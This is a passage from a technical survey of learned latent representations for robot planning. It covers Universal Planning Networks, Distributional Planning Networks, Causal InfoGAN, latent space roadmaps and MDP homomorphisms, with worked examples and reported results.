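All three methods take the skills as given, and the skills determine what the robot can represent. Konidaris and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a room. If its controllers drive it to the middle of a wall, it needs symbols for being at each wall. If they instead make it follow a wall until it reaches a corner or a door, it needs symbols for the corners, even though the room is the same. A robot with no skill for turning a bottle upright gets no symbol for an upright bottle unless another skill depends on it, and planning can't make up for the missing symbol.

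The theory indicates which skills are worth having. A good skill can start from many states and ends in few. This makes it more likely that one skill's effect set lies inside the next skill's initiation set. In the corridor, Creep is therefore a better skill than Dash, even if Dash is faster.

Quartey, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition*, relax the assumption by training each skill from human demonstrations. Each trained skill outputs both motor commands and a prediction of which predicates will become true as it runs. An ordinary planner can then chain the skills in orders that the demonstrations never showed, and replan when a predicted effect doesn't occur. But here a person has to write the PDDL file, with all its predicates and operators, before training starts.

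## Universal Planning Networks: training the encoder through the planner

A robot with symbols built from its skills can work out which skill to run next, but someone has to supply the skills. Srinivas and colleagues instead plan motor torques from camera images. In their Universal Planning Networks (UPNs), they train the image encoder so that a particular planner, gradient descent on a sequence of actions, produces the right torques. During training, they run the planner, compare its plan with what an expert did, and adjust the encoder to bring the two closer. Earlier methods mostly trained the encoder on a different task, such as reconstructing images, and relied on the result suiting the planner.

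### An inner loop that plans, an outer loop that learns

The network receives colour images of the present scene and the goal, each 84 by 84 pixels. It also receives the robot's joint angles and velocities, because a single image doesn't show how fast an arm is moving. The inner loop turns these inputs into a plan:

1. The encoder maps each image to 128 numbers, giving $z_0$ for the start and $z_g$ for the goal. The network then mixes the joint readings into $z_0$.
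2. The planner draws a random sequence of actions $a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}$, with every entry between −1 and 1.
3. The forward model rolls the sequence out from $z_0$ to a predicted end state $\hat z_H$.
4. The planner moves every action a short way down the gradient of the latent distance to the goal:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{plan}}=\|\hat z_H-z_g\|^2 .$$

Steps 3 and 4 repeat 40 times, and only the actions change. Srinivas and colleagues use a Huber loss here, which is quadratic near the goal and linear farther out, so distant goals don't produce very large gradients. They call this by far the most important trick for getting the network to train.

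The outer loop needs a demonstration: an expert that travelled from the first image to the second by taking actions $a^*$. It compares the finished plan $\hat a$ with those actions,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{imitate}}=\|\hat a-a^*\|^2,$$

and changes the weights of the encoder and the forward model to reduce the difference. This is possible because each planning update is a differentiable formula, which makes the finished plan a function of the weights. Backpropagation carries the error through all 40 updates and, within each update, through every step of the rollout. A planner that allows this is called *differentiable*.

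Training updates the weights to reduce the imitation loss, not $\mathcal L_{\text{plan}}$ directly. Reducing $\mathcal L_{\text{plan}}$ directly would encourage the encoder to collapse. A collapsed encoder does badly on the imitation loss because its plans can't depend on the goal, while the expert's actions do.

Images enter only at the start and the goal, and the training target is a list of actions, so the encoder never has to predict an image. Representing a distractor that doesn't affect the expert's actions doesn't reduce the loss. No loss compares the forward model's intermediate states with encodings of the images the expert saw along the way. The rollout therefore needs to be accurate only in ways that affect the plan, and its intermediate states may not match those of the real robot.

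### Two actions on a line

Take a robot at position 0 that has to reach position 1 in two actions. Let the encoder return the position unchanged, and let the next state equal the state plus the action. The robot ends at $a_1+a_2$, so

$$\mathcal L_{\text{plan}}=(a_1+a_2-1)^2,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{plan}}}{\partial a_1}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{plan}}}{\partial a_2}=2(a_1+a_2-1).$$

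The remaining error is $e=a_1+a_2-1$. With step size 0.1, each update changes each action by $-0.2e$ and their sum by $-0.4e$, so the new error is $0.6e$. If both actions start at zero, $|e|$ falls from 1 to 0.6, 0.36, 0.216, 0.130 and, after five updates, 0.078. The plan is then about (0.46, 0.46).

Suppose the expert took (0.5, 0.5). The imitation loss is $2\times0.039^2\approx0.003$, even though the forward model is perfect, because the planner used all its updates before the error reached zero. The outer loop can fix this by stretching the latent space. If the encoder multiplies every position by $s$ and the forward model adds $s\,a$, each update multiplies the error by $1-0.4s^2$. At $s=\sqrt{2.5}\approx1.58$ that factor is zero, so a single update removes the error. Training an encoder to reconstruct positions would not favor 1.58 over 1, since both scales preserve the same information.

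Longer plans are harder to keep stable. With $H$ actions and no stretching, the factor is $1-0.2H$. For ten actions it is −1, and the plan overshoots back and forth indefinitely. For fifty, the longest horizon Srinivas and colleagues used for their point robot, it is −9, and the error grows rapidly. The Huber loss limits the size of each overshoot.

Both actions also receive the same update, so the difference between them never changes. A plan that starts at (0.9, −0.3) converges to (1.1, −0.1), which reaches the goal but wastes effort and doesn't match the expert. To match the expert from any random initial plan, the network needs a latent space in which wasteful plans also end up far from the goal. Training the network to match the expert could be how latent distances come to reflect the expert's habits, such as steering around an obstacle.

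### Planning for longer at test time

Srinivas and colleagues tested UPNs in simulation on a point robot and a three-joint arm, which both had to reach a goal among obstacles and distracting objects. They compared UPNs with two imitators trained on the same demonstrations. The *reactive* imitator maps the two images directly to the next action. The *autoregressive* imitator uses a recurrent network to output a whole action sequence, which tests whether a UPN's advantage comes only from repeated computation. The UPN and the autoregressive imitator both execute one action and then replan.

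In the hardest setting, the arm faced new goals in new arrangements of obstacles:

| Demonstrations | Planning updates at test time | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 40 | 38.1% |
| 20,000 | 160 | 64.44% |
| 40,000 | 40 | 64.78% |
| Expert | – | 73.12% |

Quadrupling the number of planning updates helped about as much as doubling the data. With 160 updates and more demonstrations, the UPN matched the expert. The expert scored low because it was a set of policies trained by reinforcement learning, one for each obstacle layout, and they often missed the goal. When one missed, Srinivas and colleagues redrew the images with the goal where the arm had stopped, which made the run a correct demonstration for the new goal.

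Extra updates don't always help. In *The Differentiable Cross-Entropy Method*, Amos and Yarats (2019) trained a small network to fit a curve by unrolling ten steps of gradient descent. Its predictions were good after ten steps but quickly got worse when they changed the number of steps. The network had learned a surface on which ten steps of descent reached the right answer, even though the surface had no minimum there. They suggest that training from several starting points could prevent this. UPNs start every plan from random actions, which may be why they kept improving with more updates.

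### Latent distance as a reward

To see what the encoder had learned, Srinivas and colleagues measured the latent distance from one starting pose of the arm to 150 random final poses. Some positions just below the start were farther away in latent space than some physically more distant positions above it. The latent distances therefore reflected the obstacles, which a planner needs when a wall separates two nearby points. However, this test covered only one starting pose, and the paper reports no overall measure of how well latent distance tracks route length.

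A more demanding test discards the planner and uses the encoder as a reward. A reinforcement-learning agent receives

$$r(o_t,o_g)=-\|E(o_t)-E(o_g)\|^2$$

and no other signal that it is getting closer to the goal. In practice, Srinivas and colleagues use the Huber distance and pass it through a decaying exponential, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. They ran this on an obstacle layout where the expert succeeds only about half the time, and compared encoders from the two imitators and from a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns by reconstructing images:

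| Method | Fixed goal | Varying goals |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, reactive imitator's encoder (RIL-RL) | 0% | 0.01% |
| Reinforcement learning, autoregressive imitator's encoder (AIL-RL) | 0% | 4.72% |
| Reinforcement learning, VAE encoder (VAE-RL) | 20.23% | 24.67% |
| UPN planning with 160 updates, no reinforcement learning (UPN-160 Imitation) | 45.82% | 47.99% |
| Expert | 46.77% | 51.1% |
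| Reinforcement learning, UPN encoder (UPN-RL) | 69.84% | 71.12% |

The imitators learned from the same expert actions as the UPN, so access to actions can't explain the difference. Their training never used the distance between two encodings, which the UPN's planner depended on at every update. The VAE did better than the imitators but reached only about a third of the UPN encoder's score. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger generative model might have narrowed that gap. The last row is evidence more about the latent geometry than about planning, because the agent got extra practice on the task and the planner didn't.

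The encoder also transferred between robots. Srinivas and colleagues trained a UPN on 40,000 trajectories of the point robot moving around obstacles. They drew useless limbs on the robot in 40 different styles so that the encoder would tolerate an unfamiliar body. They then used the encoder's latent distance to reward a simulated four-legged "ant" with eight joints. The ant can't use the point robot's forward model because its actions are joint torques, but the way around the obstacles is the same. The ant learned much more successfully with this reward than with rewards from the other encoders. It also learned better than it did with a reward based on its true straight-line distance to the goal, which ignores obstacles. The approach also worked on a task lasting 8,000 simulation steps, although the ant needed up to ten billion steps of practice.

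Transferring the reward to a humanoid required additional steps. The system used the humanoid's position to redraw it as a point robot before encoding the image. The humanoid also needed a separate reward for staying upright, because without one it learned to prop itself up near the side walls.

### Removing the demonstrations

UPNs need many expert demonstrations. Recording 20,000 of them at one a minute would take a person more than 300 hours. With plentiful data, the autoregressive imitator nearly matched the UPN, so building in a planner helps most when demonstrations are scarce. The metric is also specific to the training tasks. It captures the distinctions that matter for imitating those experts around those obstacles, and nothing in the training makes it meaningful for an object the experts never moved.

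Yu, Shevchuk and colleagues (2019) removed the need for expert demonstrations in *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks*. When a robot moves at random, its actions are a valid way to reach wherever it ends up, though not necessarily a fast one. Redrawing the goals in the UPN experiments applied the same idea to failed runs. Here, all the training data comes from random movement, and the last image of each segment serves as the goal.

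Random data creates a new problem, because many action sequences lead to the same place. On the line, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1.5, −0.5) all end at position 1. A network trained with squared error learns to output the average of these sequences, which may not work when the dynamics are more complicated. For example, if half the sequences pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average runs into it.

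Distributional Planning Networks (DPNs) therefore model a distribution over action sequences. The planner works on *latent actions* $u$, one for each time step, and a small network decodes each into a motor command. During training, another network $q$ reads the actions the robot really took and proposes a starting value of $u$. The planner runs 20 gradient updates from there, and training minimises

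$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPN}}=-\mathbb E_{u\sim q(u\mid a)}\big[\log p(a\mid o_{\text{start}},o_{\text{end}},u)\big]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(u\mid a)\,\|\,p(u)\big).$$

The first term rewards recovering the robot's actual actions. The second penalises $q$ for straying from $p(u)$, a standard Gaussian that doesn't depend on the actions. The starting value can therefore carry some information about which of many routes the robot took, but the penalty discourages encoding all the actions in it, so the planner still has to use the images. At test time the actions aren't available, so the planner draws its starting values from $p(u)$.

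A plan made this way should reach the goal but may take a slow route, like those in the random data. Yu and colleagues therefore keep only the encoder and use its latent distance as a reward for reinforcement learning, which can find faster routes. They compare this distance with three other goal metrics, based on a VAE, the raw difference in pixels, and an *inverse model*, which learns to predict the actions taken between two images.

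The rewards differed most clearly on a task where a gripper had to pull a simulated rope into four different shapes. With the DPN reward, the rope's beads ended about 0.05 centimetres from their targets on average, and none of the other rewards led to effective learning. The inverse model's distance fell to nearly zero as soon as the gripper was in the right place, even if it hadn't touched the rope. The inverse model had to track the arm to predict actions, but it could do so without representing the rope's shape.

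Collecting the random data on a real Fetch robot took about 28 hours for reaching and about a day for pushing. DPN and the inverse model did about equally well at reaching, which depends only on the arm's position. With the DPN reward, the robot succeeded in pushing a stuffed animal to a target, but with the inverse model it pushed the toy no farther than the middle of the table. Yu and colleagues tested each final policy only three times, so these results show that the method can work on a real robot but not how reliably.

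None of the DPN tasks required a detour around an obstacle. Random trajectories rarely take the shortest route, so there is less reason to expect DPN distances to reflect obstacles as UPN distances did. DPN distances were also not tested as a planning objective, since every reported result comes from reinforcement learning.

### Training through other planners

Later work applied the same principle to other planners. The cross-entropy method is hard to train through because it keeps the best $k$ samples and discards the rest. A tiny change to the model usually leaves that selection the same, so its derivative is usually zero. Amos and Yarats instead give each sample a weight between 0 and 1 that changes smoothly with the scores, with the weights summing to $k$. They used the resulting planner to learn a compact space of action sequences for two simulated walking tasks. Searching that space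 took 1,000 sampled trajectories per decision instead of 10,000 and performed almost as well.

*DiffTORI* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses *objective mismatch*, where a model with lower prediction error isn't necessarily better for control. It builds on TD-MPC, which plans by sampling in a latent space trained on rewards, and replaces the sampler with a differentiable optimiser. It keeps TD-MPC's prediction losses and adds a loss on the chosen actions, whose gradient flows back through the optimiser to the encoder. DiffTORI outperformed earlier methods across 15 image-based control tasks. Like TD-MPC, it optimises predicted reward instead of distance to a goal image.

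### What gradient descent needs from the latent space

UPNs rely on gradient descent on latent distance, starting from random actions, to reach the goal. Training makes this more likely to work for the goals and obstacles in the demonstrations, but nothing guarantees it for others.

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, show what can happen without training through the planner. They used a fixed, pretrained image encoder and a forward model trained only to predict the next latent state. In a maze, gradient descent found plans whose predicted end states were close to the goal, but when the simulator executed them, the robot didn't get closer. The planner had exploited errors in the model. The cross-entropy method showed almost no gap between predicted and actual results on the same task.

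Agrawal and colleagues tried two repairs. The first executed the planner's own plans in the simulator and retrained the model on what really happened. The second, adversarial training, looked for the small changes to each latent state and action that most increased the prediction error, and trained the model to predict correctly despite them. The figures are success rates in per cent:

| Task | Gradient descent, original model | After retraining on its own plans | After adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
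|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot in a maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Crossing a wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |

More data on the planner's mistakes helped on only one of three tasks, so unfamiliar states can't be the whole explanation. Adversarial training also made the cost surface smoother, with fewer local minima. It let gradient descent match or beat the cross-entropy method on these tasks in about a tenth of the time.

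Adversarial training changes only the forward model, so it can't correct misleading distances in the encoder's latent space. UPNs also change the encoder, as do later gradient-based planners that reduce the curvature of latent trajectories, such as the one in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (Wang, Bounou et al., 2026).

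## Causal InfoGAN: learning states that can be searched or interpolated

Universal Planning Networks need an expert's actions to learn from. *Learning Plannable Representations with Causal InfoGAN* (Kurutach, Tamar and colleagues, 2018) instead uses recordings of random movement and ignores the actions. Its model plans a *walkthrough*, a sequence of images leading from the present scene to a goal image, with each image at most $h$ time steps from the next. If no route exists, the planner should report that. The walkthrough contains no motor commands, so a separate controller has to get the robot from each image to the next.

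Causal InfoGAN contains an image generator, but it searches for a route among *abstract states*, the latent states of this model.

### Generating pairs of images

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into an image. The discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the real data, and the generator learns to raise that estimate for its own images. This training does not give the noise a useful structure, so InfoGAN, an earlier extension, adds a second input $s$ to the generator. It rewards high mutual information between $s$ and the image, which makes $s$ recoverable from the image.

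Causal InfoGAN applies this idea to pairs. It draws an abstract state $s$ from a fixed distribution and a next state $s'$ from a learned transition model $T(s'\mid s)$. The generator $G$ takes both states and some noise $\eta$, and returns two images, $o$ and $o'$. The discriminator $D$ compares them with real pairs recorded at most $h$ steps apart, so two realistic images of a rope can still fail if no real rope moves that far in the time. The full objective is

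$$\min_{G,T}\max_D\;\mathbb E_{\text{real}}[\log D(o,o')]+\mathbb E_{\text{generated}}[\log(1-D(o,o'))]-\lambda\,I(s,s';\,o,o').$$

The first two terms are the GAN loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the mutual information $I$. Kurutach and colleagues want the states to hold whatever determines which changes are possible, and the noise to hold pixel-level detail. The objective encourages this split but doesn't guarantee it, because a state that recorded the lighting would also be easy to recover from an image.

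Computing $I$ exactly would require the probability of each pair of states given a pair of images, which the generator doesn't provide. A classifier $Q$ estimates it, and training maximises a lower bound:

$$I(s,s';o,o')\;\ge\;\mathbb E\big[\log Q(s\mid o)+\log Q(s'\mid o')\big]+H(s,s'),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the pair of states. The same $Q$ appears twice, and without this the planner couldn't chain transitions.

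Mutual information stays the same when a variable's values are relabelled, so training could settle on different labels for $s$ and $s'$. For example, in a row of three rooms with doors between neighbours, 1, 2 and 3 might mean left, middle and right as first states, but 2 and 3 might have swapped meanings as second states. The move from left to middle is then 1→3, and a generator that has learned the swap still produces the correct images. But a planner reuses that 3 as a first state, where it means the right-hand room. The only move from the right-hand room is back to the middle, which is 3→3. The planner would therefore find a one-step path from the left-hand room to the right-hand one, and no path from the left-hand room to the middle.

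Because the same classifier $Q$ is used for both positions, it gives an image of the middle room the same label in either one. With the swapped labels, $Q$ would be wrong in one of the two positions, which would lower the bound. Training therefore favours one meaning per state.

### What "causal" means here

Kurutach and colleagues use "causality" to mean which observations can follow the present one. This is weaker than the usual sense. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes statistical models, which predict well while conditions stay the same, from causal models, which also predict the effects of interventions. For example, the number of storks in a European country predicts its birth rate reasonably well, but bringing in more storks would not raise the birth rate.

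A GAN can model interventions if someone supplies the causal structure. *CausalGAN* (Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) starts from a given graph in which gender affects whether a face has a moustache. Selecting faces that have moustaches yields men, while setting the moustache by intervention also yields women with moustaches, who don't appear in the training photographs.

Causal InfoGAN has no such graph, and unlike the later Causal-JEPA, it makes no causal claims about objects. Its data comes from a robot acting on the world, but the model never receives the actions, so it can't separate changes the robot made from changes that would have happened anyway. If a draught moved a curtain during the recordings, a plan could include the curtain moving, even though the robot can't move it. The paper excludes such cases by assuming the system is deterministic and fully observed.

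### Three kinds of abstract state

Kurutach and colleagues pair each kind of state with a planner that suits it:

| Abstract state | Transition model | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| One of $N$ symbols (one-hot) | A learned probability for every pair of symbols | Dijkstra's algorithm |
| $N$ yes-or-no values (binary) | A network that sets the probability of each value, given the state and a random action vector | Dijkstra's algorithm |
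| $N$ real numbers (continuous) | A Gaussian step away from the present state, with learned variance | Straight-line interpolation |

For the first two, the planner draws an edge from $s$ to $s'$ whenever $T(s'\mid s)$ exceeds a small threshold $\epsilon$. Too low a threshold creates false links, because very unlikely transitions then count as possible. The edges are directed, as in a plan graph.

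The binary version needs its random action vector because the model draws each value independently. Suppose that from state 00 the world can move to 01 or 10, but never to 11. If each value were 1 with probability one half, the model would produce 11 a quarter of the time. If the model first draws a random action, one action can lead to 01 and the other to 10. These actions only make the transitions random and needn't match anything the robot does. The binary values serve as symbols, like those Konidaris and colleagues derived from given skills, but are learned from pairs of observations alone.

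In the continuous version, the next state is

$$s'=s+\delta,\qquad \delta\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma(s)),$$

and an extra loss penalises large variances. Without that loss, the entropy term in the bound would favour large steps.

The reason for interpolating is easiest to see with the same variance $\sigma^2$ everywhere. A plan of $m$ steps has to cover the displacement $\Delta=s_{\text{goal}}-s_{\text{start}}$, and its log-probability is a constant minus

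$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^m\|\delta_i\|^2 .$$

For steps with a fixed sum, this penalty is smallest when the steps are equal, so the most probable plan is a straight line with evenly spaced waypoints. With $\sigma=0.1$ and a goal one unit away, ten equal steps give a penalty of 5. Covering half the distance in one step and the rest in nine equal steps gives about 13.9.

A probable latent path is useful only if it corresponds to a feasible path in the real world. The discriminator is supposed to ensure this by forcing the generator to turn small, likely latent steps into realistic pairs of images. If the generator does this everywhere, each step along a straight line through latent space is a change that can really happen. Later work derives straight-line planning from contrastive learning instead of building it into a transition model.

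Even within the model, a straight line only approximates the most probable path. The learned variance differs between states, so that path may bend around a region where steps are very small. Interpolation also gives the same waypoints in both directions, so it can't represent a one-way door.

### Obstacles and straight lines

The argument for interpolation fails when a wall cuts the space in two. The continuous states fill a cube, from −1 to 1 in every dimension, and the generator is a continuous function. Khayatkhoei, Elgammal and Singh (2018), in *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that a continuous function can't map one connected region onto separate pieces. If every real image shows a block either above the wall or below it, the generator must also produce images that show neither. In their simplest example, the real data lie only at −2 and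 +2, and the generator also produces values between them.

A straight line from a state above the wall to one below it decodes into images that change continuously, so some of them must be these impossible images. No route exists between the two states, but interpolation always returns one.

The failure can be hard to spot in a finished plan. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (2020) finds that when a GAN is trained on data in separate pieces, its output changes very steeply between those pieces. If the steep region is narrow, evenly spaced waypoints can fall on either side of it. Every image in the plan then looks real, even though the block jumps through the wall from one image to the next.

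Interpolation can handle some obstacles that leave a way round. A generator can represent a bent corridor as a straight strip of latent space, so that interpolation follows the corridor. An obstacle in the middle of a table is harder to handle, because the positions around it form a ring and the latent cube has no matching hole. If the generator produces only possible images, the encoding has to cut the ring somewhere. Two neighbouring positions on either side of the cut are then far apart in latent space, and the line between them can't follow the short route that joins them on the table.

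*Latent Space Roadmap for Visual Action Planning* (2020) compares the two planners on a simulated task of rearranging four boxes, which has 288 possible arrangements. For 1,000 pairs of start and goal, the plans decoded from straight lines contained only failing transitions, and some of the images showed the same box more than once. Graph search in the same latent space found correct plans for every pair. The follow-up by Lippi, Poklukar and colleagues (2021), *Enabling Visual Action Planning for Object Manipulation through Latent Space Roadmap*, explains that the part of latent space covered by real data is generally not connected, so a straight line can leave it. The encoder was a variational autoencoder that wasn't trained for interpolation, so the failure doesn't directly apply to Causal InfoGAN. Graph search also found no correct plans when training omitted a loss that pushes different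 arrangements apart.

### Where the generator is used

Causal InfoGAN uses its generator at three points:

1. **Training.** The generator produces the image pairs that train the transition model and $Q$.
2. **Encoding the start and goal images.** $Q$ works for simple observations such as coordinates. It learns only from generated images, though, and was inaccurate on real ones. For real images, the system instead searches for the state whose generated image matches best:
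$$s^*(o)=\arg\min_s\,\min_{s',\eta}\|o-G(\eta,s,s')\|^2 .$$
3. **Rendering the waypoints.** For each waypoint, the generator takes the state, the next state in the plan and a noise sample that stays fixed throughout. The system keeps the first image of each pair. It repeats this with different noise and returns the walkthrough that scores best on a learned test of realism.

Between encoding and rendering, the search for a route uses abstract states only. Dijkstra's algorithm and interpolation never look at an image.

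The encoding step brings back the pixel-by-pixel comparison that critics of reconstruction object to. If a thin rope in the wrong shape matches the goal image almost as well as one in the right shape, the planner may find a route to the wrong goal.

### Plans for a moving particle

Kurutach and colleagues first run tests with a particle in a square two units wide, using coordinates as observations instead of images. In *Tunnels*, a wall completely separates an upper room from a lower one, and a narrow tunnel connects the left and right halves of each. In *Door-key*, the particle has to collect a key in one corner before it can pass through a door. The observation includes a 1 if the particle holds the key and a 0 if it doesn't. *Rescaled door-key* replaces the 1 with 0.1.

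The model used four binary values, enough for 16 abstract states. The baselines grouped observations by Euclidean distance and planned between the centres of the groups. A hand-written test checked each plan for feasibility, and counted a correct report that no route exists as a success:

| Task | Causal InfoGAN | K-means | K-means over windows of time | Spectral clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
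| Tunnels | 98% | 12.25% | 7% | 8.75% |
| Door-key | 98% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Rescaled door-key | 97% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

K-means did slightly better than Causal InfoGAN on the ordinary Door-key task. Holding the key there changes the observation as much as crossing half the room, so K-means puts states with and without the key in different groups. After rescaling, holding the key changes the observation no more than a movement of 0.1 units does, and K-means mixes states with and without the key in the same groups. K-means fails in a similar way on Tunnels, because points on opposite sides of the wall can have almost the same coordinates.

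Causal InfoGAN groups observations by what can follow them, so rescaling hardly affected it. One of its binary values came to represent holding the key, and its transition model learned that this value can switch on only near the key's corner.

Kurutach and colleagues designed these tasks to show where Euclidean distance fails, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about other problems. They also started many of the Tunnels recordings near the tunnels so that the data would contain enough crossings. Still, the results show that the discrete version can learn a correct graph from suitable recordings, including which places have no route between them.

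### The rope test

Kurutach and colleagues tested the continuous version on a harder problem, using recordings of a robot poking a rope at random. They removed the background, converted the images to greyscale and trained a model with seven-dimensional states. They then interpolated between pairs of rope shapes using this model, an ordinary InfoGAN and a plain GAN.

A separate classifier scored these plans, and no robot followed them. The classifier was trained to tell whether two images came one step apart in the recordings, and it was 98% accurate on real pairs it hadn't seen. A walkthrough's score was the average over its transitions. For each of 57 start-and-goal configurations, every method generated walkthroughs from 400 noise samples and kept the one with the highest score. Causal InfoGAN's average score was clearly higher than those of the other two models.

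All three methods had 400 attempts each, so the ranking is fair, but choosing the best attempt by the same score that measures success inflates the absolute values. Because the score is also an average over transitions, a plan with nine perfect transitions and one impossible one scores 0.9, even though the robot can't complete it.

The version of *Learning Plannable Representations with Causal InfoGAN* (2018) that NeurIPS reviewers read had only example images for the rope. One reviewer liked the idea but called the experiments "a big disappointment" and didn't think the rope plans came close to a solution. Another asked how anyone could build a control agent from a method that generates only observations.

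### Following the plans with a robot

Wang, Kurutach and colleagues (2019) added the missing controller in *Learning Robotic Manipulation through Visual Planning and Acting*. They trained an inverse model and used its predicted actions to follow the walkthrough image by image.

In simulation, the system used straight-line interpolation to move two blocks to their goals in 90% of 50 tasks. It learned from 30,000 transitions, only 2,000 of them with action labels. Reinforcement learning on the 2,000 labelled transitions reached 16% from images, even with the true distance to the goal as its reward, and 76% when it also received the blocks' true positions. The success criterion was generous, since a result had to be within 0.5 units of the goal on a table 1.5 units wide.

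Twenty block-pushing tasks with a wall tested whether planning helped. Using the inverse model to head directly for the goal image succeeded in only 45% of them, because the model pushed the block straight at the wall. Following a generated walkthrough raised success to 90% when software chose the walkthrough and 95% when a person did. The software included an object detector because some walkthroughs contained extra blocks.

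Wang and colleagues found that, for a real rope among obstacles, straight-line interpolation tended to go through the obstacles. They let the average transition shift in a learned direction and replaced interpolation with A\*, a graph search that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to rank which states to explore first. The search sampled 50 possible next states from each state.

The search minimises Euclidean length in latent space, so it takes a detour only when links along the direct route are missing. Some links are missing because the transition model makes them unlikely. The system removes others by rendering each sampled transition as a pair of images and discarding it if a classifier labels the change infeasible. Unlike the original Causal InfoGAN search, this search therefore uses the generator, and it avoids some obstacles because of the image classifier rather than the latent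 geometry.

With fixed obstacles, a two-armed PR2 robot carried the rope around an obstacle in an example where the inverse model alone failed. The paper gives no success rate for this setting. In a harder version, the obstacles moved between trials and the model also received a picture of them. About 15% of its plans looked plausible, and the robot successfully executed 20% of those, or about 3% of all plans. The most common faults in the plans were a wrongly encoded goal and a rope that broke and rejoined somewhere else. Wang and colleagues point out that a person can catch most of these failures by looking at the rendered plan before the robot moves.

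Several of the same researchers then stopped planning in abstract states. In *Hallucinative Topological Memory for Zero-Shot Visual Planning*, Liu, Kurutach and colleagues (2020) attribute poor images and difficult training to planning in a learned latent space. Their system generates many possible images of a new scene and treats each as a node in a graph. It then finds a path with Dijkstra's algorithm, weighting the edges using a learned score for how easily one image leads to another. In simulation, it moved a block around a wall in 19 of 20 tasks and around a more complex three-part obstacle in all 20.

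## Graphs over latent states: MDP homomorphisms, Plan2Vec, PcLast and the Laplacian

Interpolation works only if straight lines through the whole latent space correspond to real routes. Planning on a graph requires much less of the latent space, because it uses latent distance only to decide which states are neighbours. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the agent finds the shortest path to the goal through landmark states and heads for each landmark in turn. Methods differ in how they learn which states are neighbours and whether they keep the graph or compress it into a new set of distances.

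### A smaller problem with the same dynamics

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of states, actions, a transition function $T$ and a reward function $R$. Van der Pol, Kipf and colleagues (2020), in *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms*, learn to replace a deterministic MDP with a simpler one. An encoder $E$, together with a matching of actions $a$ to latent actions $\bar a$, is an *MDP homomorphism* if it preserves transitions and rewards:

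$$E(T(s,a))=\bar T(E(s),\bar a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R(s)=\bar R(E(s)),$$

where $\bar T$ and $\bar R$ belong to the simpler MDP. Acting and then encoding gives the same result as encoding and then acting. For example, a robot's room may contain a lamp that affects neither its movements nor its reward. The encoder can then give "at the door, lamp on" and "at the door, lamp off" the same latent state. An optimal policy for the simpler MDP is also optimal in the original one, so the robot can plan in the small problem and act in the large one. The condition resembles the dynamics-preserving property that Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris define for options, but it applies to single actions and includes the reward.

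The forward model predicts a displacement, $\hat z'=z+\bar A(z,a)$. For each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, training minimises

$$\mathcal L=d(E(s'),\hat z')+d(R(s),\bar R(z))+\sum_{s^-}\max\big(0,\;\epsilon-d(E(s^-),\hat z')\big),\qquad d(x,y)=\tfrac12\|x-y\|^2 .$$

The transition and reward terms enforce the two equations above, but if rewards are rare, a collapsed encoder satisfies both almost perfectly. The final sum prevents collapse by penalising the model if its prediction comes closer than $\epsilon$ to any of the *negative samples* $s^-$, which are random other states from the same trajectory. Van der Pol and colleagues prove that the encoder is a homomorphism if this loss reaches zero on data that contain every state and action. In practice the loss can't quite reach zero, because a random negative sample is occasionally the true next state.

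The latent space is still continuous, so the method turns it into a finite problem:

1. It encodes 1,024 recorded states, removes duplicates and treats the rest as nodes.
2. For each node $i$ and action $a$, the forward model predicts a point $\hat z'$. Each node $j$ receives a transition probability proportional to $e^{-d(z_j,\hat z')/\tau}$.
3. The goal's latent state gets a reward of 1 and every other node gets 0.
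4. *Value iteration* repeatedly updates each node's value from the values of the nodes its actions lead to, until the values settle.
5. To act, the agent encodes its observation and uses the action values of the closest nodes.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the probability is concentrated on the closest node. Suppose the correct node lies at distance 0.01 from the prediction and the other 1,023 lie at distance 1. With $\tau=0.1$, the correct node gets a probability of 95%, but with $\tau=1$ it gets only 0.26%. The probabilities sum to one, so if the sample doesn't contain the true next state, the method links the node to whichever sampled state is closest. Performance dropped when the sample contained 256 states or fewer.

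In the tests, an agent had to collect a key and deliver it to a corner of a room. A harder version added an envelope, which the agent only had to fetch at test time. The planning methods learned from 1,000 random trajectories. The figures are the average number of steps to finish, with a limit of 100:

| Method | Key, training goals | Key, test goals | Two objects, training goals | Two objects, test goals |
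|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphism loss, one negative sample | 8.6 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| Autoencoder first, forward model afterwards | 13.0 | 10.0 | 29.6 | 22.5 |
| Autoencoder and forward model together | 23.5 | 21.0 | 60.3 | 52.7 |
| Homomorphism loss, no negative samples | 82.9 | 85.7 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| Policy learned without a model | 10.0 | 67.3 | 10.1 | 38.3 |

The two autoencoders were trained to reconstruct images, for ten times as many epochs. They performed fairly well with the single key but less well with two objects. These images suit reconstruction because each object has its own colour channel and there is no distracting background. The model-free policy did well on the goals used in training but poorly on new ones.

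The latent space for the key task looks like two copies of the room's grid. One contains the agent's positions before it picks up the key, the other contains its positions afterwards, and the two connect at the key's position. A route to "in the corner, key collected" must therefore pass through that position, even though the planner has no instruction to go there first.

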